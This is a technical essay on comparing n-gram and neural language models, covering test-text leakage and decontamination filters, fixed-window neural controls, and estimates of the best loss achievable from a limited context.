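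Giving an n-gram model as much computation as a neural network does little to improve it. Once the builder has counted the corpus and tuned the smoothing, more computation helps only if there is more text to count, and then the two models no longer have the same training text. For a claim about learning, it is better to leave computation unequal and report how much each model used. Equal computation is the right condition for a practical question, such as whether adding n-gram counts to a network is worth the extra computation.

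In *THE COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) counted n-grams up to order 6 in Dolma 3, a public training corpus, and stored the most frequent next tokens for each common context. Their transformer looks up these tokens and adds a summary of them to its input. With the same amount of computation, it had a lower loss than a standard transformer, which would have needed 46–89% more computation to match it. It trained at 93–98% of the standard speed and had no additional learned parameters.

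This way of counting parameters leaves out the table, however large it is. The largest table took 797 gigabytes of ordinary memory, about 300 times as much as the 1.3-billion-parameter network that used it. After training, Magnusson and colleagues replaced it with tables less than a tenth as large, and the network still beat the standard transformer, so the gain didn't depend on the table's full size.

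The difference in training text is a more serious problem for using this result as evidence about learning. The table summarizes a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, more than a hundred times as much text as the largest network was trained on (at most 40 tokens per parameter, or about 51 billion). Some of the gain may come from that extra text rather than from anything transformers fail to learn about n-grams. A table built only from each network's own training tokens would show how much of the gain does.

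## Test text that leaks into the training corpus

A comparison is unfair if the training documents contain the test text, even when both models train on the same documents. The web contains many copies, so a random split can easily put one copy in the training set and another in the test set. A near-duplicate is a test text that appears in the training corpus almost word for word. Any model that memorizes the copy benefits, but count models with a long context benefit most reliably.

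### How a count model copies

Suppose a test article also appears in the training corpus, taken from another website. A 5-gram model predicts the word after "at the end of" by looking up those four words. If they occur 10,000 times in the corpus, the leaked copy supplies only one of those counts and hardly affects the prediction. An ∞-gram model uses the longest match in the corpus, and a few words into the article that match usually occurs only in the leaked copy. From there to the end of the article, the model gives each of the copy's words a probability of 1.

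Smoothing reduces this effect only slightly. With the discounts used earlier to illustrate the sequence memoizer, a model that blends all orders also gives the copied word a probability close to 1 once contexts of ten successive lengths occur only in the copy. A 5-gram model has at most four such contexts, and it has none in common phrases.

If an editor changed one word of the article, both long-context models predict that word badly, and the raw ∞-gram model may give it a probability of zero. The match then starts over after the changed word. Within perhaps ten tokens, it is long enough to identify the copy, and the model resumes copying.

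### Copies, templates and quotations

In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched for repeated text in C4 (web pages), RealNews (news articles), English Wikipedia and the One Billion Word Benchmark. Their examples include exact copies and near-duplicates, such as a news agency story that begins "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say" on one site and "(AP) - New York officials say" on another, but is otherwise identical.

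A lot of repeated text is boilerplate that websites produce from templates. One 61-word sentence about wedding design occurs 61,036 times in C4's training set and 61 times in its validation set, or in about 0.02% of the documents in each. Two writers may also quote the same speech or proverb without copying each other.

One way to separate these cases is to ask whether the overlap would also appear in text written after the corpus was complete. A news story written later would not already be in the corpus, so a test story that is in the corpus is leakage. New web pages would still contain boilerplate and familiar quotations, so a model that knows them predicts new web text better. This distinction is hard to make automatically. Liu and colleagues ask whether an identical sentence is contamination or a quotation that would occur naturally in real use, and they settle for standard practice.

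### How Lee and colleagues found duplicates

Their first method finds exact copies by scanning a suffix array of the whole dataset in a single pass for every passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were common, but Lee and colleagues found no false positives when they inspected matches of 25 tokens by hand, so they doubled that length to be safe.

Exact matching misses templates in which a name or date changes every few words. The second method therefore compares whole documents by the five-word sequences they contain. The Jaccard index of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in the two together. C4 has about 360 million documents, far too many to compare every pair, so Lee and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. A hash function assigns each sequence an arbitrary number, and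 the probability that two documents have the same smallest number is equal to their Jaccard index, s. The program calculates 9,000 such numbers per document with different hash functions, in 450 groups of 20. It compares two documents further only if they agree on a whole group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that a pair of documents is flagged as a potential match is 99.5% for a Jaccard index of 0.8, 30% for 0.7 and 1.6% for 0.6. A flagged pair counts as near-duplicates if its true Jaccard index and its edit similarity are both above 0.8. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of token changes needed to turn one document into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

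The table shows how much of each validation set overlapped with the training set.

| Dataset | Examples with a near-duplicate in training | Tokens in an exact match of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 4.92% | 0.02% |
| Wikipedia | 0.72% | 0.67% |

Some duplicates had already been removed from C4, RealNews and the One Billion Word Benchmark, but the benchmark still contained pairs of sentences that differ by a single comma. Exact matching finds almost nothing in the benchmark because 90% of its examples are shorter than 50 tokens.

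Both methods can miss copies that would still help a count model. Suppose a long copy has one word replaced in every 30. Each replacement changes five of the five-word sequences, so 25 out of every 30 still match and the Jaccard index is 25/35, or 0.71, which is too low for the copy to be flagged. The unchanged runs of 29 words are about 39 tokens long, which is too short for the exact method. If an ∞-gram model needs ten tokens after each change to locate the matching passage again, it can still copy about 70% of the text.

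MinHash remains in use, often with settings that need less computation. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web corpus in many languages, uses 14 groups of 8 hashes. By the same formula, these settings find 92% of pairs with an index of 0.8, compared with 99.5% for Lee and colleagues' settings.

### The effect on perplexity

Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of existing networks on validation examples with and without a near-duplicate in the training set.

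| Network | Dataset | All examples | With near-duplicate | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | One Billion Word Benchmark | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base | RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL | RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

Transformer-XL scores 0.12 bits per token better on all examples than on unique examples alone, and the GROVER models score 0.03 to 0.05 bits better. Some of this gap could arise because repeated text is easier to predict, even for a model that has never seen it. Lee and colleagues tested this by training transformers on the original C4 and on two deduplicated versions. All the models had similar perplexity on unique validation examples, but those trained on deduplicated text did significantly worse on examples that had a copy in the original training set. At least part of the advantage on those examples therefore came from remembering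 the copies.

A count model with a long context could gain more. Suppose it has a perplexity of 10 on clean text, or 3.32 bits per token, and gives each leaked token a probability of 0.95, or 0.07 bits. Each leaked token then takes 3.25 fewer bits than the clean-text average. The table applies this difference to the shares that Lee and colleagues found.

| Share of tokens leaked | Where the share comes from | Measured perplexity | Reduction in loss |
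|---|---|---|---|
| 1.38% | C4, exact matches | 9.7 | 0.04 bits |
| 3.37% | RealNews, exact matches | 9.3 | 0.11 bits |
| 4.6% | C4, near-duplicates | 9.0 | 0.15 bits |
| 14.4% | RealNews, near-duplicates | 7.2 | 0.47 bits |

The last two rows probably overstate the effect, because 4.6% and 14.4% are shares of examples, and not every token in a near-duplicate is copied. The first two rows probably understate it, because they leave out matches shorter than 50 tokens. At the upper end of these estimates, the effect of leakage would be larger than the 0.43 bits by which the four-word LSTM beat the 5-gram model on the Penn Treebank.

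### Why leakage can favour either model

Networks memorize repeated text too. When Lee and colleagues gave a network the first 32 tokens of training documents that had duplicates, more than 40% of its continuations matched the originals almost exactly. *Merlin* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that memorization rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and that a near-duplicate contributes about 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. Timing may also matter. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, found that adding benchmark test sets late in training substantially affected the models' scores. A count model, by contrast, stores a passage completely after one occurrence, wherever it appears in the corpus.

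The bias in a comparison depends on which model copies better. Suppose a network's loss on clean text is 3.32 bits, an n-gram model's is 3.82, and 14.4% of the test tokens have leaked. Suppose also that a model that copies gives leaked tokens a probability of 0.95, and a model that doesn't has the same loss on them as on clean text.

| Which model copies | Network's measured lead |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 bits |
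| Both | 0.43 bits |
| Only the n-gram model | 0.04 bits |
| Only the network | 0.97 bits |

A 5-gram baseline can copy little of the leaked text, so leakage exaggerates how much the network has learned. With an ∞-gram baseline, leakage may hide most of the network's lead, especially if each leaked text has only one copy in training. Single copies are common. In C4, most groups of near-duplicates were pairs, although 280 groups had more than 5,000 members.

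Deduplicating the training corpus without checking it against the test set can make a comparison less fair. When many copies of a leaked passage are reduced to one, the network memorizes much less of it, but an ∞-gram model can still use the remaining copy to predict the passage. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, deduplication cut the amount of training text in the networks' output roughly tenfold.

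### Infini-gram's filter

Decontamination means removing training documents that overlap too much with the test set. Liu and colleagues used a tool called the Big Friendly Filter, which splits each training document into 13-grams and deletes the whole document if at least 80% of them occur in the evaluation data. For the Pile, they also converted the documents to lower case to catch more matches. The filter removed 1.3 million of the Pile's 211 million training documents, or 0.6%.

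Liu and colleagues also filtered RedPajama for their tests that combined n-gram counts with neural models. The filter removed 53,195 documents from the C4 portion but none of the 476 million in the Common Crawl portion. Both portions consist of web pages, and at C4's rate the filter would have removed about 69,000 documents from Common Crawl. The paper doesn't explain why it removed none, so anyone who reuses this data should check that portion again.

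An 80% threshold misses a test article embedded in a much longer page, because most of the page's 13-grams come from other text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that instead measures the overlap as a share of the test text. If 30% or more of the different 13-grams in one test sample also occur in a training document, the filter deletes that document. The table compares the shares that the two rules would calculate for three hypothetical overlaps.

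| Overlap | Infini-gram | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000-token test article inside a 10,000-token training page | Kept (10%) | Removed (100%) |
| 1,000-token training page taken from a 10,000-token test document | Removed (100%) | Kept (10%) |
| Complete copy with one changed token in every 30 | Kept (57%) | Removed (57%) |

In the third case, a changed token changes 13 of the 30 13-grams and leaves 17 intact. A researcher could apply both rules to cover the first two cases.

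Neither rule catches paraphrases. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively deduplicated corpora contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates. A paraphrase gives a count model few long matches, but a network may learn the same facts from it and use them on the test text. Leakage that remains after a strict n-gram filter may therefore favour the network.

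### Phrases the baseline is entitled to know

A filter can also remove too much. Lee and colleagues write that, for GPT-3, OpenAI removed training examples that shared even one 13-gram with an evaluation example. With this rule, one test article ending with "The views expressed in this article are those of the author and do not necessarily reflect" would remove every training document with the same disclaimer. The count model would then assign the phrase a low probability, even though it is common in opinion articles.

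This hurts the baseline's predictions for exactly the phrases that appear in the test set, so it does worse on the test than it would on other new text. If 2% of test tokens belong to such phrases and the loss on each of those tokens rises by three bits, the baseline's average loss rises by 0.06 bits per token. Lee and colleagues' deduplication has the same drawback. When a passage occurred in both the training and validation sets, they removed it only from training, so the sentence about wedding design would remain in the validation set.

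Infini-gram's 80% threshold keeps most long documents that contain a stock phrase, but it can delete short pages made up almost entirely of common text. It removed 5.3% of the Pile's GitHub documents, a larger share than in any other part of the dataset. Some of these were probably standard files that programmers copy from project to project. A new project would contain them too, so a baseline for code should arguably be allowed to count them.

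Filtering also creates a mismatch if only one model uses the filtered corpus. Liu and colleagues took their counts from the filtered Pile, but GPT-Neo and GPT-J had already been trained on the Pile, possibly including the deleted documents. Retraining a large network on filtered text is rarely practical, but the researcher can remove the overlapping documents from the test set instead. This keeps the counts intact and treats both models alike, though it makes the test set less typical of ordinary text.

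### Testing on newer text

Another safeguard is to test on text newer than the corpus. To answer doubts about their filter, Liu and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles created between April and August 2023, after the cutoff of both the Pile and RedPajama. They measured how much adding ∞-gram counts lowered the perplexity of Llama-2 13B on these articles.

| Month in 2023 | Llama-2 alone | With ∞-gram counts | Reduction in loss |
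|---|---|---|---|
| April | 5.64 | 5.48 | 0.04 bits |
| May | 5.43 | 5.27 | 0.04 bits |
| June | 5.49 | 5.21 | 0.08 bits |
| July | 4.93 | 4.93 | 0 |
| August | 4.64 | 4.46 | 0.06 bits |

The same counts had improved the same network by 0.27 to 0.30 bits on the Pile's own validation and test sets. Leakage that the filter missed could explain some of this difference. But the Pile also contains source code, emails and legal text, which repeat more than encyclopedia articles do, so the two results aren't directly comparable. When a separate classifier chose the weight of the counts for each token, the gains on new articles were larger in most months. The counts therefore help predict text that wasn't in the corpus.

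New text can still copy old text, as when a Wikipedia editor pastes a paragraph from an older web page. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) tested on Wikipedia articles written or heavily edited months after its training data was collected, and manually removed new articles that overlapped strongly with that data. Another problem is that newer text contains names and events absent from both models' training data. This may hurt a word-level count model more than a network that can represent new names as sequences of familiar word pieces.

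### Contamination in recent web corpora

Xu and colleagues used their compressed index to look for 24 benchmarks in several web-scale corpora. They cut each test question or reading passage into overlapping 50-character strings and called the entry "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty entries for four benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is a 17-terabyte filtered web corpus, and the last two columns are successive crawls from early 2025.

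| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | First 2025 crawl | Second 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| SQuAD (reading passages) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

SQuAD's contamination rate is twelve times as high in the second 2025 crawl as in the first, so the rate in one corpus is a poor predictor of the rate in another. Xu and colleagues classified the dirty entries with a language model, which labeled only 1% to 3% of them as accidental matches. Their search requires exact spelling and capitalization, so it misses altered copies.

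These rates can't be converted into a change in perplexity, because they count benchmark entries, not the tokens of an ordinary test set. They also include matches that aren't copies of the benchmark. For example, SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a match may be the original article. *Gaperon* raises a similar concern about tests built from WikiHow pages, which many web corpora probably contain, and recommends using different sources for training and evaluation. For an n-gram baseline, that advice has to be weighed against the loss of in-domain training text.

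### Scoring matched text separately

A researcher can also measure the effect of overlap without deleting anything. The 2021 retrieval paper introduced RETRO, a network that looks up similar passages in a database of training text as it makes predictions. To see how much RETRO gained from leakage, its developers split the test text into chunks of up to 64 tokens. For each chunk, they retrieved the ten most similar training passages and found the longest run of tokens that the chunk shared with any of them. They then calculated bits per byte for different cutoffs, each time using only chunks whose longest shared run was below a chosen fraction of the chunk's length. The method works for any language model.

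RETRO still improved on an ordinary transformer in chunks that shared at most eight consecutive tokens with the retrieved text, which its developers took as evidence that it did more than copy. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023) questioned this in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*. They rebuilt a smaller RETRO and sorted tokens by the length of the match that ended at each one. Tokens at the end of a five-token match had only 6% of the loss of tokens with no match. Retrieval reduced the overall loss by 11%, and almost all of that reduction came from matching tokens. When a researcher averages over whole chunks, a gain from an overlap of only a few tokens can therefore look like generalization.

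A researcher can use the same breakdown to compare a network with an n-gram model, by grouping test tokens by effective n and comparing the two models' losses within each group. Effective n depends only on the preceding text, whereas Norlund and colleagues' match length includes the predicted token, so selecting long matches would favor tokens that the n-gram model gets right. If the network has clearly lower loss where effective n is small, copying long passages can't explain its advantage. Where effective n is large, the tokens come from both leaked documents and ordinary stock phrases, and the researcher can tell these apart by using the index to retrieve the matching documents.

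## Neural models with a fixed window as a control

A neural network trained on the same clean text as an n-gram model can still outperform it by estimating better probabilities from the same few tokens or by using tokens further back. A fixed-window neural model rules out the second explanation because it uses only the last n−1 tokens, like an n-gram model of order n. Any advantage it has over that n-gram model must come from better estimation.

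If L is the loss on the test text, the gap between an n-gram model and a network with its full context splits into two parts:

L(n-gram) − L(full) = [L(n-gram) − L(fixed window)] + [L(fixed window) − L(full)]

The left bracket measures the gain from better estimation from the same tokens, and the right bracket measures the gain from a longer context. The split works for losses but not for perplexities, because the same difference in perplexity can correspond to very different gaps in loss.

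### How shared word vectors fill gaps in the counts

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described the classic fixed-window model in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). The network stores a vector, or list of numbers, for every word in its vocabulary. To predict the next word, it joins the vectors of the last n−1 words into one long vector x and computes

z = tanh(Wx + b)

p(w | context) ∝ exp(u_w · z + a_w)

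The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Training adjusts W, b, u, a and the word vectors to make the actual next words more probable.

The network has far fewer parameters than there are possible contexts. With 60 numbers per word vector and 100 numbers in z, each extra context word adds only 6,000 weights to W, whereas in a count model with a vocabulary of 10,000, it multiplies the number of possible sequences by 10,000. The network therefore has to use the same weights for many contexts.

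Suppose the training text often contains "flew to Oslo on" but never "flew to Bergen". A Kneser-Ney model can only use what followed "to Bergen" or "Bergen" elsewhere. The network can do better if it has learned similar vectors for the two cities, which it tends to do when similar words follow them, as in "Oslo airport" and "Bergen airport". In a simplified version with two numbers per word and no tanh, let the vector for "Oslo" be (2, 1), the vector for "Bergen" (1.9, 1.1) and the u vector for "on" (1, 0.5). The score of "on" is then 2.5 after "Oslo" and 2.45 after "Bergen". The exponentials of these scores differ by only 5%, so what the network learned about Oslo carries over to Bergen.

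Sharing information between similar words helps less when a word behaves unlike any other. "Kong" follows "Hong" but not words similar to "Hong", so the network has to learn the pair as an exception, whereas a count model can store it directly in its table.

### The split on the Penn Treebank

Chelba and colleagues built fixed-window models with an LSTM in place of the tanh layer. For each prediction, the LSTM processes the n−1 preceding words and then discards its internal state, so words outside the window cannot influence the next prediction. The table gives Penn Treebank results for networks trained on the actual next word, with each sentence treated independently.

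| Model | Preceding words used | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | 4 | 143 |
| Kneser-Ney 9-gram | 8 | 143 |
| Feed-forward network, n = 5 | 4 | 128 |
| Feed-forward network, n = 13 | 12 | 127 |
| LSTM, n = 5 | 4 | 106 |
| LSTM, n = 9 | 8 | 93 |
| LSTM, n = 13 | 12 | 90 |
| Ordinary LSTM | Whole sentence so far | 95 |

The LSTM with 12 preceding words does slightly better than the ordinary LSTM, so it can stand in for a network with full context. It beats the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model by log₂(143/90), or 0.67 bits per word. When both models use four preceding words, the gap is log₂(143/106), or 0.43 bits, so about 65% of the gain comes from better estimates. The other 0.24 bits come from the longer window, including 0.19 bits from the first four extra words.

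The percentages depend on the window used for the comparison. The Kneser-Ney model does not improve from order 5 to order 9 because longer sequences rarely recur in this small corpus. At order 9, the LSTM with the same window beats the count model by 0.62 bits, or 93% of the total gap. The LSTM can extract information from the fifth to eighth preceding words, which the count model also has but can't use. A researcher should therefore state the window along with the percentages, or report the losses at several windows.

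The split also depends on the control network, so the control should have the same architecture as the network under study. The feed-forward network, a version of Bengio and colleagues' design, beats the 5-gram model by only 0.16 bits when given the same four words. With it as the control for the LSTM with 12 words, only 24% of the gain would seem to come from estimation, and the rest would include the LSTM's better design as well as its longer context. The feed-forward network also barely improves with a longer window, so anyone who tested only that design might conclude that words further back hardly matter.

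#### Training on the counts themselves

Chelba and colleagues also trained the networks on the raw count ratios from an n-gram table, which makes the comparison with counting unusually direct. For each context in the training text, they gave the network the proportions of all the words that had followed it. With four preceding words, an LSTM trained this way reached a perplexity of 103, slightly better than the 106 it reached when trained on one next word at a time.

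The LSTM therefore needed no information beyond 5-gram statistics to beat the 5-gram model by 0.47 bits per word. Its advantage came from how it generalized from those statistics to sequences it had not seen. With a 12-word window, this kind of training gave the LSTM 91 instead of 90, so the benefit disappeared. A long context usually occurs only once in such a small corpus, so its table of proportions usually contains a single word anyway.

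### More data removes the advantage at short windows

Chelba and colleagues got a very different split on the One Billion Word Benchmark, which has about 800 times as much training text. The Kneser-Ney 5-gram model had a perplexity of 68 there. The table gives the perplexities of the LSTMs.

| Preceding words used | One-layer LSTM | Two-layer LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70 | 68 |
| 8 | 54 | 51 |
| 12 | 49 | 46 |
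| Whole sentence so far | 48 | 43 |

With four words of context, the one-layer LSTM is slightly worse than the 5-gram model and the two-layer LSTM equals it. With 12 words, the two-layer LSTM is 0.56 bits per word better than the 5-gram model, and all of that gain comes from the longer window.

The most likely reason is that a larger corpus contains more of the test text's five-word sequences, so there is less need for a count model to generalize from similar words. Chelba and colleagues suggest that count models may remain competitive for short texts such as voice search queries, which give a network little extra context.

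The result may still understate what a network can do with four words, because the fixed-window LSTMs were fairly small and the researchers did not tune them separately for this corpus. A much larger LSTM from other researchers reached 30.6 on the same benchmark with its full context, so a larger fixed-window LSTM might also beat 68.

The fixed-window LSTMs took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary ones because they had to reprocess the whole window for every prediction.

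### Settings that only look like a fixed window

Shortening an ordinary LSTM's training segments to save that time still leaves the model with access to words from earlier segments. Shorter segments limit how far back the training signal travels, but the LSTM carries its state from one segment to the next. When Chelba and colleagues cut the segments on the Penn Treebank from 35 words to 4, the perplexity rose only from 84 to 88. Because of the carried state, this small rise doesn't show that four words of context are nearly enough.

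Transformers have a similar problem. Suppose each layer can attend only five tokens back. The second layer receives vectors that already contain information from five tokens earlier, so its context extends ten tokens back, and the context of a 16-layer network can extend 80. To create a true fixed window, the researcher has to remove the earlier tokens from the input.

### A modern version of the 2003 model

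*Revisiting Simple Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (Sun and Iyyer, 2021) tested how much of the 2003 model's weakness came from its fixed window and how much from the way people built and trained networks at the time. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a network close to the original had a validation perplexity of 216. Enlarging it to 221 million parameters lowered this to 128.

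They then increased the depth to 16 layers and added techniques that are now standard, such as residual connections, which let each layer add to the previous layer's output instead of replacing it. The modern version, with 148 million parameters and no information from outside its window, reached about 42. A transformer of nearly the same size with a much longer context reached 25.

A poor control can greatly distort the estimated benefit of longer context. With the original design as the control, the transformer's longer context would appear to account for an improvement of log₂(216/25), or 3.1 bits per word, compared with 0.75 bits with the modern design. The modern network's window may also have been longer than the original's five tokens, but the new training methods clearly matter, since a version of the 16-layer network without residual connections had a perplexity of 660.

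#### Where the transformer starts to win

In a more closely matched test, Sun and Iyyer trained both designs with only 3 to 50 preceding tokens as input. Both had 16 layers and about 148 million parameters. The fixed-window network had the lower perplexity when the input was shorter than about 20 tokens. With longer inputs, its perplexity levelled off at around 40, while the transformer's continued to fall.

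A transformer with a shortened input is not necessarily the best possible predictor for that window, so using one to measure the advantage over a 5-gram model may give too low a result. Comparing the same transformer's performance with the shortened and full input still shows how much that particular transformer gains from the extra context.

Full transformers may also use nearby tokens imperfectly. Sun and Iyyer replaced the first attention layer, which lets the network combine information from any earlier tokens, with the fixed-window model's way of joining nearby word vectors. This lowered the transformer's perplexity from 25.0 to 24.1, an improvement of 0.05 bits per word. Limiting the first attention layer to the previous five tokens lowered perplexity by the same amount.

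#### Small differences in loss can hide large ones in ability

Sun and Iyyer also tested the two designs on LAMBADA, a dataset of passages in which the model has to predict a particular word. In the test passages, the word can be predicted only with a longer context. For this test, the modernized network's input also included a learned summary of the words before its window, so it was not strictly a fixed-window model.

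| Measure | Modernized network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on LAMBADA text | 44.5 | 41.8 |
| Accuracy on words that need longer context | 0.4% | 30.6% |
| Accuracy on the control set | 30.5% | 35.8% |

The modernized network and the transformer differ in perplexity by only 0.09 bits per word. Yet the modernized network almost never predicts the words that need longer context, while the transformer gets nearly a third of them right. Most words in ordinary text are easier to predict from the words just before them, so they dominate the average loss. A small context share in the split therefore doesn't mean the network has learned little about long contexts. To test what it has learned, a researcher needs to score the words that depend on long context separately.

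The choice of token affects these comparisons too. On a character-level benchmark, the modernized network scored 1.63 bits per character and the transformer 1.12. The modernized network's window covered 15 characters, or about two or three words, so the summary of earlier text would have had to make up for much more missing information.

### Estimating the best loss for a given window

The lowest average loss a model can reach using only the previous k tokens is the conditional entropy, H(k). A perfect n-gram model of order k + 1 would reach this loss, because it would give every possible next token its true probability after those k tokens.

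A real fixed-window network has an expected loss of at least H(k), and usually more. The left bracket in the split is therefore a lower limit on how much an n-gram model loses through imperfect estimation, and the right bracket is an upper limit on how much of the full network's advantage requires a longer context. A better control network moves some of the gap from the right bracket to the left.

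Researchers can't calculate H(k) from counts for long contexts, because most long contexts never recur. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated it by training transformers on stretches of text and recording the loss separately at each position. When a transformer predicts the eleventh token of a stretch, for instance, it has exactly ten tokens of context, so its average loss there is the loss of a network with a ten-token window. One training run therefore gives results for every window up to the maximum length.

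The loss at each position is an upper bound on H(k). Cagnetta and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of text, and the losses at short windows stopped falling. On TinyStories, several transformer designs and Mamba, a network without a transformer's attention layers, converged on almost the same curve. This suggests that the curve is close to the true H(k), though all these networks could share a weakness. Cagnetta and colleagues note that in simple artificial languages, a different kind of network can learn more than transformers do from the same data.

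They also include infini-gram among the models that agree. This is hard to reconcile with the section on suffix arrays, where a capped version of infini-gram stopped improving after three tokens of context on the same collection of stories. The agreement may hold only for the shortest windows or with a different way of filling in missing counts.

TinyStories may also be an especially favourable case, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, and transformers may be unusually good at learning probabilities that other transformers produced. However, two transformer designs also agreed on WikiText, which people wrote.

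#### How the useful window grows with the data

Over the short windows Cagnetta and colleagues used for their fit, each doubling of the context reduced the loss by about 20% on TinyStories and 17% on WikiText. But a network can benefit from distant tokens only if it has enough training text to learn how they affect the next one.

In their theory, a network can learn to use tokens at a given distance only when the real correlation between tokens that far apart exceeds the chance correlations in the corpus. The real correlation falls roughly as distance^(−β), and the chance correlations in a corpus of P tokens are about 1/√P, so the longest useful distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Doubling that distance takes about 3.4 times as much text for TinyStories, where the measured β is 0.88, and about 3.7 times as much for WikiText, where it is 0.94.

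This helps explain why Chelba and colleagues found different gains on their two corpora. Going from 4 to 12 preceding words improved results by 0.24 bits on the Penn Treebank and by 0.51 to 0.56 bits on the much larger benchmark. The corpora also differ in vocabulary and subject matter, so the comparison is not a direct test of the theory.

The theory divides a network's loss into two parts, much as the fixed-window control does. One part is H(k) at the longest useful distance, and the other comes from imperfect use of tokens within that distance. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, the second part shrank faster than the first as the data grew, so more text helped mainly by extending the useful window. They expect n-gram models and shallow networks not to follow this pattern, because poor estimates within the window would still add a lot to their loss. The experiments reached useful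 distances of only a few tens of tokens, far less than the contexts of current large models.

### Tree-grams as a second estimate

Das and colleagues used the same estimate of H(k) to judge the tree-gram, a fixed-window network with a very different structure. A tree-gram starts with a vector for each position in its window. At each layer, it merges some neighbouring vectors in pairs by multiplying their corresponding numbers, and passes the others on alone. With n = 32, the number of vectors falls from 32 to 17, 9, 5, 3 and 2. A second pass back down through the layers then produces the prediction.

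On TinyStories, tree-grams matched the estimated H(k) up to about n = 8. Two very different kinds of network therefore reach almost the same loss with up to seven preceding tokens, which makes the estimate more credible for windows of that length. A researcher could treat the estimate as the score of a nearly perfect n-gram model and measure how far a real count model falls short of it. Smoothed count models matched the tree-grams when n was small but fell behind as n grew. This resembles Chelba and colleagues' finding that a network has little advantage over a good count model when the window is short and the corpus is large.

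Das and colleagues also trained a version of Bengio and colleagues' network with the same number of parameters as the tree-gram. Its loss was higher than the tree-gram's at every window size. The loss fell as the window grew to n = 16 but rose at n = 32. This rise must come from the network or its training, because H(k) can't increase as context is added.

At longer windows, deep transformers beat the tree-grams in two separate comparisons. In the first, the transformers that Das and colleagues used to estimate H(k) had trained on about six times as much text, counting repeated passes, so their lead could partly reflect extra training. The second, the matched comparison described in the section on storage and parameter counts, doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because Das and colleagues made the deeper transformers narrower to keep the total size equal. At n = 16, a 12-layer network had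 832 numbers per vector, compared with 2,640 in a one-layer network.

A tree-gram also grows with its window. With vectors of 1,024 numbers, it has 37 million parameters at n = 3 and 140 million at n = 32, so part of its improvement with a longer window may come from the added parameters. Chelba and colleagues' LSTM avoids this problem because it uses the same weights for every word in the window.

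### Learning a language that is an n-gram model

The true probabilities of natural text are unknown, so H(k) is always an estimate. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* avoids this problem with artificial languages. The researchers created random n-gram models, generated 50,000 training strings from each, and tested how well different methods recovered the original probabilities. Each symbol depended only on the n−1 symbols before it, so the strings had no longer-range structure to learn.

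They compared two kinds of language. In one, the next-symbol probabilities for each context were drawn independently of those for every other context. In the other, each symbol had a vector, and a formula with shared parameters computed the next symbol's probabilities from the vectors of the preceding symbols, much as in Bengio and colleagues' network.

The table shows the KL divergence, which is how much a model's average loss per string exceeds that of the true n-gram model, so a perfect model would score zero. The counting column shows the best result from several smoothing methods.

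| Probabilities | Order | Symbols | Counting | Fixed-window network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 6 | 8 | 3.0 | 60.9 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary | 6 | 16 | 50.4 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
| Shared | 6 | 16 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Shared | 4 | 256 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Shared | 8 | 256 | 67.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Shared | 12 | 256 | 89.9 | 11.2 | 34.0 |

Counting clearly beats the networks when the probabilities are arbitrary, because the probabilities in one context are then unrelated to those in another. With 8 symbols and an order of 6, there are 32,768 contexts. The training strings average about 40 symbols each and contain about 2 million in total, which gives about 60 examples per context. With 16 symbols, counting does much worse because there are over a million contexts and only about two examples of each. The networks do even worse, because similar contexts don't have similar probabilities.

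With shared parameters, the fixed-window network is best in every row. The transformer is slightly worse than counting in the smaller languages but far better in the larger ones. At order 8 with 256 symbols, the fixed-window network's loss is about 58 nats per string lower than counting's, or nearly 1.5 nats per symbol. The transformer depends more on sharing. When every symbol had its own independent weights, the transformer's advantage over counting at the same order and number of symbols fell from about 51 nats per string to 14, while the fixed-window network's advantage grew to about 77.

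A window that is too long does little harm to the fixed-window network. When the researchers doubled the window from the correct length in the order-8 language, the network's divergence rose only from 9.06 to 9.14, while the counting model's rose from 67.6 to 73.7.

The count methods didn't include Kneser-Ney smoothing. It would probably help little in the arbitrary languages, where shorter contexts are poor guides to longer ones. It might do better than the tested methods in the shared languages, but a gap of 1.5 nats per symbol is several times larger than the usual difference between good smoothing methods on natural text.

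A network can therefore achieve much lower loss than a count model even when there is nothing to learn beyond n-grams. The transformer estimated the same n-gram probabilities more accurately than the count model did. Its lower loss is no evidence of grammar, long-range structure or any other regularity outside the last n−1 symbols, because these languages contain none.

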